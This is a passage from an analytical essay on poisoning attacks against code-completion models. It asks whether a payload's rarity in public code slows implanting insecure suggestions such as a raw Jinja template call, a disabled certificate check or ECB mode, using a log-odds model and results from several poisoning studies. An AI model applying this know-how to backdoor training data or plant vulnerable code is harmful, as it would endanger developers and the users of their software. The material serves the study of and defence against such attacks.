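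The base rates only partly support the explanation. For up to 5 of the 32 successes behind the 80% rate on path traversal, the model may have suggested the payload even without poisoning. But the YAML payload had a base rate of zero, like the Flask payload, and in 2023 all three attacks implanted it without much trouble, so a base rate of zero at k = 10 does not indicate that a payload will resist poisoning. The researchers did not report the token probabilities that would show whether the YAML payload was more likely than the Flask payload before poisoning.

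The three counts may also measure different things. `send_file` is a general-purpose function that programmers often use harmlessly, for example to send a file whose name is fixed in the code. If the researchers searched for the function's name, their 504 matches include those uses. The Flask count covers only one combination of two calls. Part of the difference between 7 and 504 could come from how much code each search had to match.

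### What three payloads can show

The highest rate for SIMPLE on path traversal, 80%, means 32 successes in 40 prompts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 90%. Rates nearer 50% have wider intervals, such as about 31% to 60% for 18 successes in 40. Small differences between payloads are therefore meaningless, including Flask's two-prompt lead over path traversal after the second epoch of SIMPLE. The intervals also account only for the choice of prompts. Another fine-tuning run, with other original files or the same files in a different order, might give a different rate. SIMPLE's successes on Flask went from 7 to 18 to 14 over successive epochs, which suggests that this variation could be substantial.

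More prompts and more runs would make each rate more precise, but there would still be only three payloads. If rarity had no effect and the payloads differed in difficulty for unrelated reasons, the rarest would still be the hardest to implant one time in three, and the success rates would rise with the counts, from 7 to 87 to 504, one time in six. No result from three payloads could therefore meet the usual 5% standard for a relationship between rank in rarity and rank in difficulty.

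With only three payloads, any property that sets the Flask payload apart fits the results as well as its count does. Its trigger context was also the most common of the three, so the poisoned files had to outweigh more clean examples of the secure alternative. It is also the only payload that starts differently from its secure alternative. `send_file` and `send_from_directory` both begin with `send_`, and `yaml.load` and `yaml.safe_load` both begin with `yaml.`, so the poisoned files need to change the model's output only after that shared beginning. `jinja2.Template().render()` and `render_template` share no beginning, so the poisoned files have to change the output from the start.

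The imports in a file favour the other payloads too. A file that calls `yaml.safe_load` has normally imported `yaml`, which is all the insecure call needs. A Flask file that calls `render_template` need not import `jinja2`, because Flask uses that library internally. Without that import, the payload would fail at runtime, and a model that has learned to use only imported names may be less likely to generate it. This obstacle does not depend on how often the payload occurs in public code.

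The strongest evidence for the researchers' claim is that the payload was hard to implant in both versions, even though they had changed the number of original files, removed the separate trigger and increased the number of suggestions. The difficulty is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one design. However, both versions used the same Flask payload, collection of code and family of models, so the repetition confirms that this payload was hard to implant but doesn't show why.

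The researchers ran all three attacks on the SQL injection payload in 2024, so they could have added it as a fourth point by counting its occurrences in the code they had already collected. If the four success rates had followed the order of the four counts, the probability of that happening by chance would have been one in 24, or about 4%.

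## Why a rare payload should take more training to implant

Aghakhani and colleagues expected a rare payload to need larger parameter changes, but did not estimate how much larger. A short calculation gives a rough answer. It is only an illustration, because it reduces all the continuations a code model could produce to two and assumes that every poisoned example influences the model equally. It separates how long the payload takes to become likely from how likely it eventually becomes, which are easy to confuse.

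### A model with two options

Suppose that in the trigger context a code model can produce only the payload or the secure alternative. Let p be the probability of the payload and z its log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The two options are equally likely when z = 0, and the secure alternative is more likely when z is negative. Log-odds are convenient here because a language model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible token and converts these scores into probabilities. With two options, z is the payload's logit minus the secure alternative's.

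A poisoned example shows the model the trigger context followed by the payload. The cross-entropy loss on it is −ln p, whose slope with respect to z is −(1 − p). Training moves z in the direction that lowers the loss, so one poisoned example raises z by

r(1 − p).

Here r is the step size, which combines the learning rate with how strongly training on one example changes the model's output for similar examples. The factor 1 − p also appears with a full vocabulary. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) shows that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the gradient of the log-odds multiplied by 1 minus the probability of the correct token. Each example therefore moves an improbable payload by almost the full step, and the steps shrink as the payload becomes more likely.

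Adding up the steps gives the number of examples. Since 1 − p equals 1/(1 + e^z), raising z by a small amount dz takes (1 + e^z)dz/r examples. Summing from the starting value z₀ up to 0, where the payload has a probability of one half, gives

rN = 1 − z₀ − e^(z₀),

where N is the number of poisoned examples. The last column below uses r = 0.05, an arbitrary value, to turn the result into a count.

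| Starting probability p₀ | Starting log-odds z₀ | rN | N if r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.2 | 3.1 | 62 |
| 1% | −4.6 | 5.6 | 112 |
| 0.1% | −6.9 | 7.9 | 158 |
| 0.01% | −9.2 | 10.2 | 204 |

A payload with a starting probability of 0.1% is a hundred times rarer than one at 10%, but needs only about 2.6 times as many poisoned examples. Each further tenfold drop in the starting probability adds about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, to rN. The difference between a rare payload and a very rare one would matter little to an attacker who can plant a few hundred files.

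The gap can still look enormous to someone who stops training early. The next table follows two of these payloads through the same training.

| Poisoned examples (r = 0.05) | Payload that starts at 10% | Payload that starts at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 50% | 2.1% |
| 158 | 81% | 50% |
| 240 | 89% | 79% |

After 62 examples, attack@10 would be 99.9% for the common payload and 19% for the rare one. After 158 examples, it would be at least 99.9% for both.

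Aghakhani and colleagues reasoned that the same poisoned files would have less effect on a rare payload. Here, though, the first 62 examples raise the log-odds z more for the rare payload (by 3.1) than for the common one (by 2.2), because the rare payload's steps stay close to full size. The rare payload remains less likely only because its z started much lower.

### Honest examples and the end point

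A real fine-tuning set also contains honest files in which the same context leads to the secure alternative. Each of these lowers z by rp. If q is the poisoned share of the context's examples, the average change per example is

q · r(1 − p) − (1 − q) · rp = r(q − p).

Training raises p, the model's probability of producing the payload, when it is below q, the payload's probability in the training data. It lowers p when p is above q, and p settles where the two are equal. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives the general rule for a single token. The gradient on the logits is the model's probabilities minus the probabilities in the training data, so it is zero when the two match.

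A payload's rarity before poisoning affects how fast its probability approaches q, but doesn't change q. With 160 poisoned examples and 100 honest ones, the probability would approach 62% whether it began at 10% or at 0.001%. With 160 poisoned examples and 10,000 honest ones, it would approach 1.6%, so a payload that began at 10% would become less likely.

Honest examples slow the payload's rise. If half the context's examples are poisoned, raising the payload's probability from 10% to 40% takes 3.8/r poisoned examples, and raising it from 0.1% to 40% takes 8.7/r, or 2.3 times as many. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) derives a similar equation, in one logit difference, for how a model learns a context. In its analysis, a context with k equally correct continuations takes k times as long to learn, early in training, as a context with only one. The derivation applies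 to a simple linear model with far more capacity than it needs, so that learning one context does not disturb another. The two-option calculation also assumes that contexts do not disturb each other, which may not be true in a code model.

Rarity affects only how quickly the model learns the payload, so it matters only if training stops before the model has finished learning it. Fine-tuning often stops early. Aghakhani and colleagues trained for three epochs in most of their runs, and a company adapting a model to its own code might train for only one.

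The calculation also gives a rough check on the rarity explanation. The YAML payload was about twelve times as common as the Flask payload. If their starting probabilities differed by the same factor, and the YAML payload started at 5% or less because the clean model never suggested it, the Flask payload would need at most 1.7 times as many poisoned examples to reach a probability of one half. It should therefore have reached the YAML payload's first-epoch level before the end of the second epoch. The 2023 results for SIMPLE fit this well, with the Flask payload well behind after one epoch and level after two. The COVERT results do not fit, since that attack often implanted the YAML payload after one epoch but hardly ever implanted the Flask payload, even after three.

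A twelvefold difference in starting probability is too small to explain that failure. The Flask payload may have started at a much lower probability than its count suggests, or legitimate calls to `render_template` may have kept its probability low. The value of r may also have been smaller because the model generalized less from Flask code in docstrings to executable Flask code.

The calculation also cannot explain why the path traversal attacks became less successful between the second and tenth epochs of training. With two fixed options and a constant r, p can only move steadily towards q and stay there.

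### Payloads of several tokens

Most payloads are several tokens long, and the model has to produce every token correctly. If five tokens are uncertain and training has raised each to a probability of 0.8, the whole payload has a probability of 0.8⁵, or 0.33. With ten such tokens, it would be 0.11. Most suggestions could therefore lack the complete payload even if every token were the model's first choice at its position.

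Five uncertain tokens take less than five times as long to learn as one. During training the model predicts each token from the real tokens before it, so each poisoned file trains it on all five. But the probability of the whole payload reaches one half only when each of the five tokens reaches about 0.87, and the last part of that climb is slow because the training steps shrink as the probabilities rise. The table compares two payloads that both start at a probability of 0.1%. One has a single improbable token and is otherwise certain, and the other has five tokens that start at 0.25 each. The calculation treats the tokens as independent, although in a real model they share parameters.

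| Poisoned examples (r = 0.05) | One improbable token | Five uncertain tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 62 | 2.1% | 11% |
| 158 | 50% | 43% |
| 240 | 79% | 59% |

The payload with five uncertain tokens starts ahead but later falls behind. Two payloads with the same base rate can therefore respond differently to the same poisoned files, and which one looks harder to implant depends on when the researcher measures. Adding up the log-probabilities token by token, as in the earlier Flask example, shows which kind a payload is.

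A payload that is rare in public code could be hard for a model to predict at only one token or at several. If the payload is a well-known call that programmers seldom use in the trigger context, the model may assign a low probability only to the first token and predict the rest easily. If it is a call from an obscure library, the model may have trouble predicting the library's name, the method and each argument.

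### Whether a low count means a low starting probability

The argument so far assumes that the payload is improbable to the model. Rarity explains this only if a low count in public code causes the low probability. The best evidence that counts matter comes from studies of facts. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared models' accuracy on quiz questions with the number of training documents that mentioned both the question's subject and its answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, was 25% on questions with about 10 such documents and over 55% on questions with about 10,000.

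People who could read the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that questions about obscure subjects are not inherently harder. In an experiment, Kandpal and colleagues chose 100 questions from each range of counts, deleted every matching document from a training corpus, and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many documents and changed little on those that had few, which the original model had mostly got wrong. The number of documents therefore affects what a model learns.

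The effect is much weaker than proportional. When the number of documents grows a thousandfold, from 10 to 10,000, the odds of a correct answer grow less than fourfold. The comparison is loose because accuracy averaged over many questions is not the same as the probability of one answer, but it is a reason not to assume that a payload with a twelfth of the occurrences starts with a twelfth of the probability. If the true difference in starting probability is smaller, rarity explains even less of the gap between the Flask and YAML payloads.

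In the study, when the subject and the answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning only the answer no longer predicted accuracy. In code, the equivalent of this joint count is how often the payload appears in its trigger context, which Aghakhani and colleagues did not report. The study's questions also ranked similarly by count across five training corpora, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, compared with the 0.15 that Nik Khah found for exact sentences from novels. This makes it more plausible that a payload rare in one collection of code was also rare in CodeGen's training data. But most of the quiz facts occurred between 100 and 100,000 times, and chance affects counts that large much less than it affects a count of 7.

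For code, the closest evidence is a benchmark of calls to cloud services. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) wrote 622 Python tasks for *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*. Each task stops just before a call to a particular Amazon or Microsoft function, and the prompt contains the imports and a comment describing what the function should do. A suggested call is valid if it names the right function and supplies arguments that the function accepts. They tested twelve models, taking one suggestion per task by always choosing the most probable token. They also counted how often each function occurs in The Stack v2. The table gives the percentage of valid calls for five of the models and the average for all twelve.

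| Model | 0–10 occurrences | 11–100 | 101 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekCoder-1.3B | 5% | 23% | 79% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 12% | 37% | 84% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 25% | 57% | 89% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 35% | 70% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 79% | 94% |
| Average of twelve models | 19% | 52% | 86% |

The pattern holds for every model in the study. Jain and colleagues also measured StarCoder2-15B's perplexity on the tokens of the correct call, which is closer to the quantity in the two-option model. Perplexity was higher for rare functions than for common ones, so the model starts from a lower probability when it has trained on few examples of a call.

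The counts of 7, 87 and 504 don't belong in these columns, although one happens to fall in each. They come from the 18,310 repositories that Aghakhani and colleagues searched. The Stack v2 is far larger, so a call with 7 occurrences in their collection could have hundreds there. Rare cloud functions also tend to be new, and some may have unusual arguments, although the researchers chose functions of varied complexity within each group to limit this.

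In the same study, StarCoder2-3B's average over all tasks rose from 42% to 87% when the researchers added a short specification of the right function to the prompt. The model could write most calls once it had their names and arguments. A poisoned file also spells out the payload in full, so a model's failure to recall a rare call unaided is evidence of where training would start, but little evidence of how fast it would proceed.

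*Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (2025) reports an even larger contrast. Four code models invented 12.75% of calls to public libraries and 85.25% of calls to functions defined within a particular project. Frequency is only part of the reason, because the models also lacked the project's own code, which contains the right names.

Some results weaken the link between how often something appears in training data and how well a model learns it. *LMEnt* (2025), which tracks facts through training, found that models learned some facts with only 1 to 10 mentions, a net gain of 8%, while forgetting some with more than 1,000, a net loss of 5.2%. It concludes that frequency alone does not determine what a model learns, and suggests that when a fact enters training may also matter. Nik Khah also found that small differences in count hardly affected a model's loss. Rarer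 payloads tend to start with lower probabilities, but the rarer of two payloads could still start out equally likely or more likely.

### Whether a low starting probability slows fine-tuning

The other half of the argument is that a model takes longer to learn output to which it assigns a low probability. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with facts in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, each question 170 times, using ten different prompts, and called a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts. When its performance on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs, it had learned most of the known facts but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 epochs, it had learned all of the unknown facts.

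The two-option model predicts this pattern, with a large difference in speed and none in the end point. But the agreement is partly due to the experiment's design, because each question appeared with only one answer, so the training data contained no competing honest answer and q was 1. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) found the same order, with the model nearly perfect on known facts within one or two epochs and learning the new facts later.

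Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, made more detailed measurements that can be compared with the calculation. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to give the catalogue numbers of 800 medical terms. Before fine-tuning, they drew 50 answers for each term at temperature 1 to estimate the starting probability of the correct answer. They then recorded, for each term, the first epoch at which the model's most probable answer was correct.

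| Correct answers among 50 before fine-tuning | Average time to learn |
|---|---|
| None | 11.4 epochs |
| Some, but under 10% | 3.4 epochs |
| 10% or more | 1.0 epoch |

The slowest group took 3.4 times as long as the middle group. A model guessing at random among the catalogue's 18,961 entries would start at about 0.005%. The two-option formula gives rN = 10.9 for that starting point and 3.9 for one of 5%, a ratio of 2.8. The observed ratio is somewhat larger, and it understates the difference because 30% of the terms without a single correct answer remained unlearned after 20 epochs. The comparison is only approximate, since a catalogue number is several tokens long and the most probable answer can have a probability below one half. It suggests that the logarithm is about right, but that strings the model hardly associates with the context take somewhat longer to learn than the formula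 predicts.

When Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi analysed the predictors of learning speed together, terms with at least one correct answer before fine-tuning were learned at about 2.7 times the rate of the others. Learning was also faster when the catalogue number appeared more often in medical papers or curators had linked the term to more diseases, but the frequency of the term itself did not predict speed. A term can be common in print while its number is absent, so the result supports measuring a payload's probability in the model, or at least counting how often it appears in its trigger context.

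Each epoch in this experiment contained five differently worded prompts per term, so the slowest group needed about 57 exposures on average and the middle group about 17. Aghakhani and colleagues' fine-tuning set contained 160 poisoned files that all taught the same payload, and the model saw each file once per epoch. If a payload behaved like one of these medical terms, one epoch would usually have been enough, even for a model that had never produced it. The models and training methods differ too much for a precise forecast, and the medical terms had no competing answers in the training set. Still, the comparison suggests that slow learning alone doesn't explain an attack that still fails in its third epoch.

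Later studies also find that unfamiliar material is slow to learn, but some cast doubt on whether it eventually reaches the same level as familiar material. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) compared three kinds of biomedical identifier and found the largest gains in the middle of the frequency range. Names that were rare in training barely improved, while very common ones had little left to gain. The two-option model shows the same pattern if training stops early. With r = 0.05, 62 examples add about 40 percentage points to an option that starts at 10%, but only about two points to one that starts at 0.1% or 90%.

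*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) studied models that continued training on documents with updated facts. Frequency in the original training data best predicted whether a model would learn an update. The models made small, brief gains on rare people and places, and never learned some of them. The difference between rare and common subjects remained in OLMo, whose new documents came from the same distribution as its original training data, so unfamiliar subject matter cannot account for it. The models also lost the updates about common people and places after learning them for a few epochs. In a 100-epoch run with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, recall of facts peaked between the third and fifth epochs and then collapsed, while perplexity continued to improve.

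That rise and fall resembles what happened to the path traversal payload with longer training. A rare payload also might not catch up with more training, since the model could lose it before learning it fully. Gekhman and colleagues found no permanent failures, but they tested the model on the same facts it had trained on. A poisoning attack is a harder test because it has to work on code the model has never trained on.

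*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) finds that confident wrong answers can also slow learning. As a model learns facts in pre-training, it begins to give such answers about people who were not in its training data. When the researchers then fine-tuned the model on those people, it took many steps to correct the answers, and its knowledge of the original people deteriorated quickly in the meantime. For a payload, the secure alternative corresponds to the confident wrong answer, and how strongly the model already favors that alternative is part of the starting log-odds.

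### Models also memorise rare strings

Language models can reproduce strings that were rare in their training data, which seems to conflict with the idea that rarity protects against poisoning. Elsewhere in the same study, Aghakhani and colleagues doubled the fine-tuning set but kept the same 160 poisoned files, and the attacks succeeded almost as often. Citing two studies by Carlini and colleagues (2019 and 2021), they argue that this is unsurprising because large models memorise rare training data such as private user information, so learning from a small number of poisoned files is "not hard". However, they explain the Flask result by saying that a rare payload is hard to teach.

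The two statements can both be true because they concern rarity at different times. The Flask payload was rare before fine-tuning, which lowers its starting probability, p₀. The poisoned files were rare within the fine-tuning set, which affects how often the model trains on the payload and how many honest examples compete with it. However, a low p₀ doesn't provide much protection if a model can memorise someone's telephone number from a few copies, since that number is about as improbable as a string can be before the model trains on it.

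Memorising a private string is easier than implanting a payload in two respects. A telephone number usually follows text that appears nowhere else, such as its owner's name and address, so the training data contains no other continuation and q is close to 1. The context before a payload also appears in unpoisoned files, which continue it with the secure alternative. Researchers also usually test memorisation by prompting the model with the text that preceded the string in training, whereas an attacker needs the model to produce the payload in a stranger's new code. Memorisation is therefore strong evidence that models can learn improbable strings, but weaker evidence that they will use them in new files.

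*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) lies between the two cases, because the researchers inserted paraphrased texts about invented people and things instead of exact copies. During the pre-training of a one-billion-parameter model, a program adjusted the number of inserted texts so that the probability of the correct answers would rise steadily from zero to 0.08. The program changed only 0.012% of the training data, but that came to 26 million tokens, far more than 160 Python files contain. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn entirely new associations from a very small fraction of its data, but not that it can learn them from a small number of files.

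### Surprising text has wider effects

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) found in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* that the more surprising a new text is to a model, the more it changes the model's answers to other questions. This at first seems to reverse the argument. They wrote 1,320 short texts, each ending in one of twelve keywords, such as a colour or a country. They trained a model on each text separately, adding it to 20 to 40 consecutive batches of ordinary training data, and then gave the model otherwise unrelated prompts on the same theme, such as the colour of sand. After training on a text claiming that people most often associate joy with vermilion, the model sometimes described sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion.

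They called this effect priming and measured it as the keyword's probability after training divided by its probability before, averaged over the unrelated prompts. The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave the keyword in the new text before training on it. Priming was clear when this probability was below about 0.001 and very small above that. The relationship held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and it was already visible after a model had seen a text three times, 20 batches apart.

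Sun and colleagues also tested whether the keyword's low probability caused the priming. They rewrote the 48 texts with the strongest priming effects to lead up to the keyword gradually, which made it more probable without changing the content. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in the other two models, although the models still learned the original texts.

These results concern how far a learned association spreads, whereas the two-option model concerns how long it takes to learn. The same factor, 1 − p, may contribute to both. A surprising keyword gets nearly full-sized training steps for longer, and it needs a larger total change in log-odds to reach a high probability. Reaching 90% takes a change of 13.7 from 0.001%, but only 4.4 from 10%. A larger total change has more chance to affect other contexts. Sun and colleagues considered a similar explanation and found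 support for it in PaLM 2, where priming rose with memorisation over the first five training steps. They did not find this link in Llama or Gemma, and they regard the mechanism as unresolved.

Their measure of surprise is also closer to a base rate than to an occurrence count. They used the same keywords across very different texts, so an everyday word such as "purple" could be highly improbable in one text and expected in another. The comparable case in code is a familiar call in an unfamiliar place. If the finding carries over, a payload that is improbable in its trigger context might take longer to implant there but then spread more easily to other contexts.

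The 2023 runs of SIMPLE do not refute this, even though the Flask payload did not appear in suggestions for prompts without the trigger. Priming is a relative measure, so only comparing token probabilities before and after poisoning would show whether the payload had spread.

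## Whether other poisoning experiments show the same pattern

If rarity in public code slows poisoning, rare payloads should have lower success rates than common ones in other experiments too. Four other studies report success rates for different payloads or kinds of payload, but only one also counts how often the payloads occur. The results depend on how the poisoned files present the payload. Direct poisoning includes the whole payload as ordinary code. Indirect poisoning puts it in documentation text or leaves part of it out, so the model has to generalize further to suggest it in a developer's program.

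### A rerun of the same attacks with new counts

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, repeated the three attacks of Aghakhani and colleagues as baselines for their own attack. They used the same small CodeGen model and the same numbers of fine-tuning and poisoned files, but collected their own code. They followed the 2023 design, with a separate trigger.

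One of their payloads was the direct Jinja call. The other two each change one argument of a common call. The payload for exposure of sensitive information (CWE-200) makes a server listen on every network interface of its computer, including any that outsiders can reach, whereas the secure version specifies one address. The payload for improper certificate validation (CWE-295) turns off the check that `requests`, a popular Python library, performs by default to confirm that a web request has reached the genuine server.

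The table shows how many of 432,243 files contained each payload. It also shows the share of suggestions that contained the payload when the trigger was a comment, averaged over three epochs of 400 suggestions each.

| Payload | Files containing it | SIMPLE (in code) | COVERT (in documentation) | TROJANPUZZLE (partly withheld) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flask, CWE-79 | 10 | 39.2% | 7.2% | 8.0% |
| Server address, CWE-200 | 24 | 43.5% | 34.8% | 1.9% |
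| Certificate check, CWE-295 | 471 | 39.2% | 33.5% | 39.6% |

The count for the Flask payload agrees fairly well with the earlier one by Aghakhani and colleagues, who found 7 occurrences in 614,901 files. Both collections contain one or two per 100,000 files. Yan and colleagues drew their fine-tuning files at random from the 432,243, so the clean files would have included about 2 with the Flask payload, 4 with the server address and 87 with the disabled certificate check. The poisoned files outnumber the clean files containing any one of these payloads, by a wide margin for the Flask payload and the server address. As in the original experiment, any large effect of rarity would have to come mainly from what CodeGen learned before fine-tuning.

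### Payloads shown as ordinary code

With SIMPLE, the direct attack, rarity made no visible difference to the share of suggestions containing the payload. The Flask payload and the disabled certificate check each appeared in exactly 470 of 1,200 suggestions over the three epochs, although the certificate payload was in 47 times as many files. Yan and colleagues also planted three sets of rewritten payloads as ordinary code, all presumably almost absent from public code. Two of the sets did nearly as well as the originals, and the third did worse.

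A gap does appear in attack@10, where the Flask payload turned up at least once for 54% of prompts on average, compared with 74% for the server address and 75% for the certificate check. The gap is about eight prompts in 40, roughly the most that the choice of prompts alone would usually produce. When the Flask payload appeared, it took up 7.2 of the ten suggestions on average, compared with 5.2 for the certificate check. The poisoned model therefore seems to have suggested the Flask payload often in some files and not at all in others. A low starting probability might explain the prompts where it never appeared, but so might differences between the files, such as their imports.

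The rerun did not reproduce the delay in learning the Flask payload. SIMPLE succeeded on 22, 22 and 21 of 40 prompts after one, two and three epochs, compared with 7, 18 and 14 in 2023. The slow start that fitted the two-option calculation so well may therefore have been peculiar to the original runs. The two teams used the same attack, payload and model, yet their results after one epoch differed by 15 prompts in 40. That is about twice the average gap between the Flask payload and the other two in the rerun. The teams' clean files, test prompts and perhaps training settings differed, and any of these could have affected the results more than the payload's rarity.

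The rerun also gives different results for how far a planted payload spreads beyond its trigger. In 2023, only the two more common payloads spread, which seemed to fit a low starting probability for the rare one. Yan and colleagues found the following numbers of insecure suggestions out of 400 for prompts without the trigger, again with SIMPLE.

| Payload | Files containing it | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 |
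|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flask | 10 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Server address | 24 | 165 | 106 | 78 |
| Certificate check | 471 | 30 | 10 | 9 |

The Flask payload again hardly spread. But the server address, almost as rare, appeared in 41% of suggestions after one epoch, while the much more common certificate payload appeared in 7.5%. How far a payload spreads therefore does not follow how often it occurs in public code. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model has more difficulty confining a payload to the trigger when the payload changes an argument the programmer has to supply anyway. Also, only 404 files called the relevant function, so the fine-tuning set contained few clean examples to counteract the poison.

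### Direct poisoning with payloads that were already familiar

The first experiments on poisoning code models also used direct poisoning, but each payload was a single word or number. Schuster and colleagues attacked GPT-2 and Pythia. Pythia is an older kind of code model that predicts names, such as those of methods and settings, from a program's structure. They tried to make both models suggest ECB, a weak encryption mode that reveals repeated content, or SSLv3, an obsolete version of the protocol that protects web connections. With GPT-2 they also tried a low iteration count for deriving a key from a password, which makes the password easier to guess. They could not test this on Pythia because it does not predict numbers.

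The table shows GPT-2's confidence in the payload in three real projects, using an attack intended to work in all files. Confidence is the payload's probability after a program has discarded the impossible completions and rescaled the probabilities of the rest to add up to 100%.

| Project | Payload | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| basicRAT | ECB | 3.8% | 100% |
| NetEase | ECB | 3.8% | 100% |
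| Remi | SSLv3 | 6.0% | 100% |

In a larger test covering both models, poisoning raised confidence from 0–20% to 30–100% in almost all cases. ECB went from never being GPT-2's first suggestion to always being first. These figures are for model poisoning, so they likely overstate the effect of mixing the same files into a large training set.

Schuster and colleagues give no occurrence counts for the payloads. They describe ECB as still in use and SSLv3 as common in older code, which is consistent with the starting confidences of 3.8% and 6.0%. These differ by only 0.5 in log-odds, so the two-option calculation predicts almost the same learning time for both payloads. The case studies therefore show that it is easy to implant payloads to which a model already assigns a few percent probability, but they don't test how rarity affects poisoning.

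Attacks aimed at a single project illustrate how secure examples reduce a model's confidence in a payload. In these attacks, the poisoned set also included files outside the targeted project that used the secure alternative. Confidence in ECB reached 100% in the basicRAT project but fell from 5.2% to 0.7% in other files, and confidence in SSLv3 outside the Remi project fell from 12.4% to 0.7%. The two-option calculation predicts both a rise inside the targeted project and a fall outside it.

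### A comparison of broad kinds of vulnerability

Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* that the type of vulnerability does not influence whether an attack succeeds. If that held for individual payloads, it would be evidence against a large effect of rarity. However, their experiment compared groups of weaknesses, and the results varied more between groups than the conclusion suggests.

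They studied models that write short pieces of Python from English descriptions. They replaced between 5 and 40 secure examples in the training set with insecure ones, or about 0.7% to 5.8% of the total, and left the descriptions unchanged. The insecure code came from one of three groups:

- unsafe handling of outside input, with 13 kinds of weakness
- insecure configuration, with 4
- poor protection of data, such as weak encryption, with 7

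The researchers ran 72 experiments, covering every combination of three vulnerability groups, eight poisoning rates and three models, and checked the generated code by hand. The poisoning rate accounted for 37% of the variation in success, the model for 35%, and the group for only 3.75%.

The payload's share of the variation in success rates depends on how widely the researchers varied everything else. Here the number of poisoned examples varied eightfold, and the models ranged from a small one trained from scratch to two pre-trained on large amounts of code. Almost any effect of the payload would look small beside the effects of these differences. But average success rates were 28.5% for data protection, 24.1% for configuration and 18.9% for input handling, so attacks in the easiest group succeeded about 1.5 times as often as those in the hardest.

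Cotroneo and colleagues do not report how often the payloads appear in public code, and each group mixes several payloads that could differ widely in rarity. They also counted an attack as successful if the generated code had any weakness from the relevant group, whether or not it matched a particular payload. Rarity could therefore have a strong effect within each group that their data would not show. They attribute the differences between groups to the length of the insecure examples, which averaged 28 tokens for input handling and about 20 for the other groups. The same explanation could apply to the Flask payload, which is longer than a change to a single argument.

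The order of the groups also changed from model to model. The following results are for 20 poisoned examples, about 2.9% of the training set.

| Model | Input handling | Configuration | Data protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT (pre-trained) | 4 of 34 | 9 of 33 | 11 of 33 |
| CodeT5+ (pre-trained) | 14 of 34 | 12 of 33 | 11 of 33 |
| Seq2Seq (trained from scratch) | 3 of 34 | 3 of 33 | 2 of 33 |

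Input handling was the hardest group to implant in CodeBERT and the easiest in CodeT5+. The payloads were equally common in public code in both cases, although the two models' training data may have differed. Seq2Seq is a useful control because it had never been trained on public code, so a payload's rarity there could not affect it. Its three results are almost equal, as we would expect if rarity explained the differences in the other models. But they are also so low that no group could have scored much lower, and a change of a few examples would alter their order.

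### Payloads in documentation or partly withheld

The evidence that rarity matters is stronger for indirect poisoning. In the rerun by Yan and colleagues, moving the payload from code to documentation cut the Flask payload's share of suggestions from 39.2% to 7.2%. It cut the server address's share only from 43.5% to 34.8% and the certificate payload's from 39.2% to 33.5%. This agrees with the 2023 experiment, in which COVERT almost always failed on Flask, although it succeeded more often in the rerun, in 27 of 120 tests instead of 3.

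The two-option calculation suggests why rarity might matter more here, where learning is slower. In the earlier example of direct poisoning, payloads that started at 10% and 0.1% reached 89% and 79% after 240 poisoned examples. If each example moves the model 2.5 times less because the payload is in documentation, the same 240 examples bring the two payloads to only 67% and 10%. The gap between them grows from 10 percentage points to 57.

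Two details of the COVERT results do not fit this account well. If the model were learning the Flask payload slowly, more training should help considerably, but the payload's share of suggestions rose only from 6.3% after one epoch to 7.3% after two and 8.0% after three. The file counts are also a poor predictor of success. Success is almost five times higher for the payload with 24 files than for the one with 10, but nearly the same for the payloads with 24 and 471. If success rose smoothly with the logarithm of the count, the difference between 24 and 471 would be the larger one, because that interval is more than three times as long on a log scale.

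The payload's share of its context explains part of this. The server address appeared in 24 of the 404 files that called the function, or 5.9%, and the disabled certificate check in 471 of 4,124, or 11.4%. The second payload is about twenty times as common by count but only about twice as common by share. If the starting probabilities followed these shares, the similar COVERT results for the two payloads would not be surprising. Rarity could still explain why the Flask payload failed if its share of its own context was far lower.

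Another result makes that less likely. When Yan and colleagues replaced the trigger comment with an arbitrary import statement, COVERT planted the Flask payload in 25.2% of suggestions instead of 7.2%. The certificate payload fell to 21.0%, below the Flask payload, while the server address rose to 60.5%. The payloads were as rare as before, so rarity alone cannot account for the 7.2%. The Flask payload still trailed the certificate payload by attack@10, at 38% against 63%, so some difficulty remained, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the trigger.

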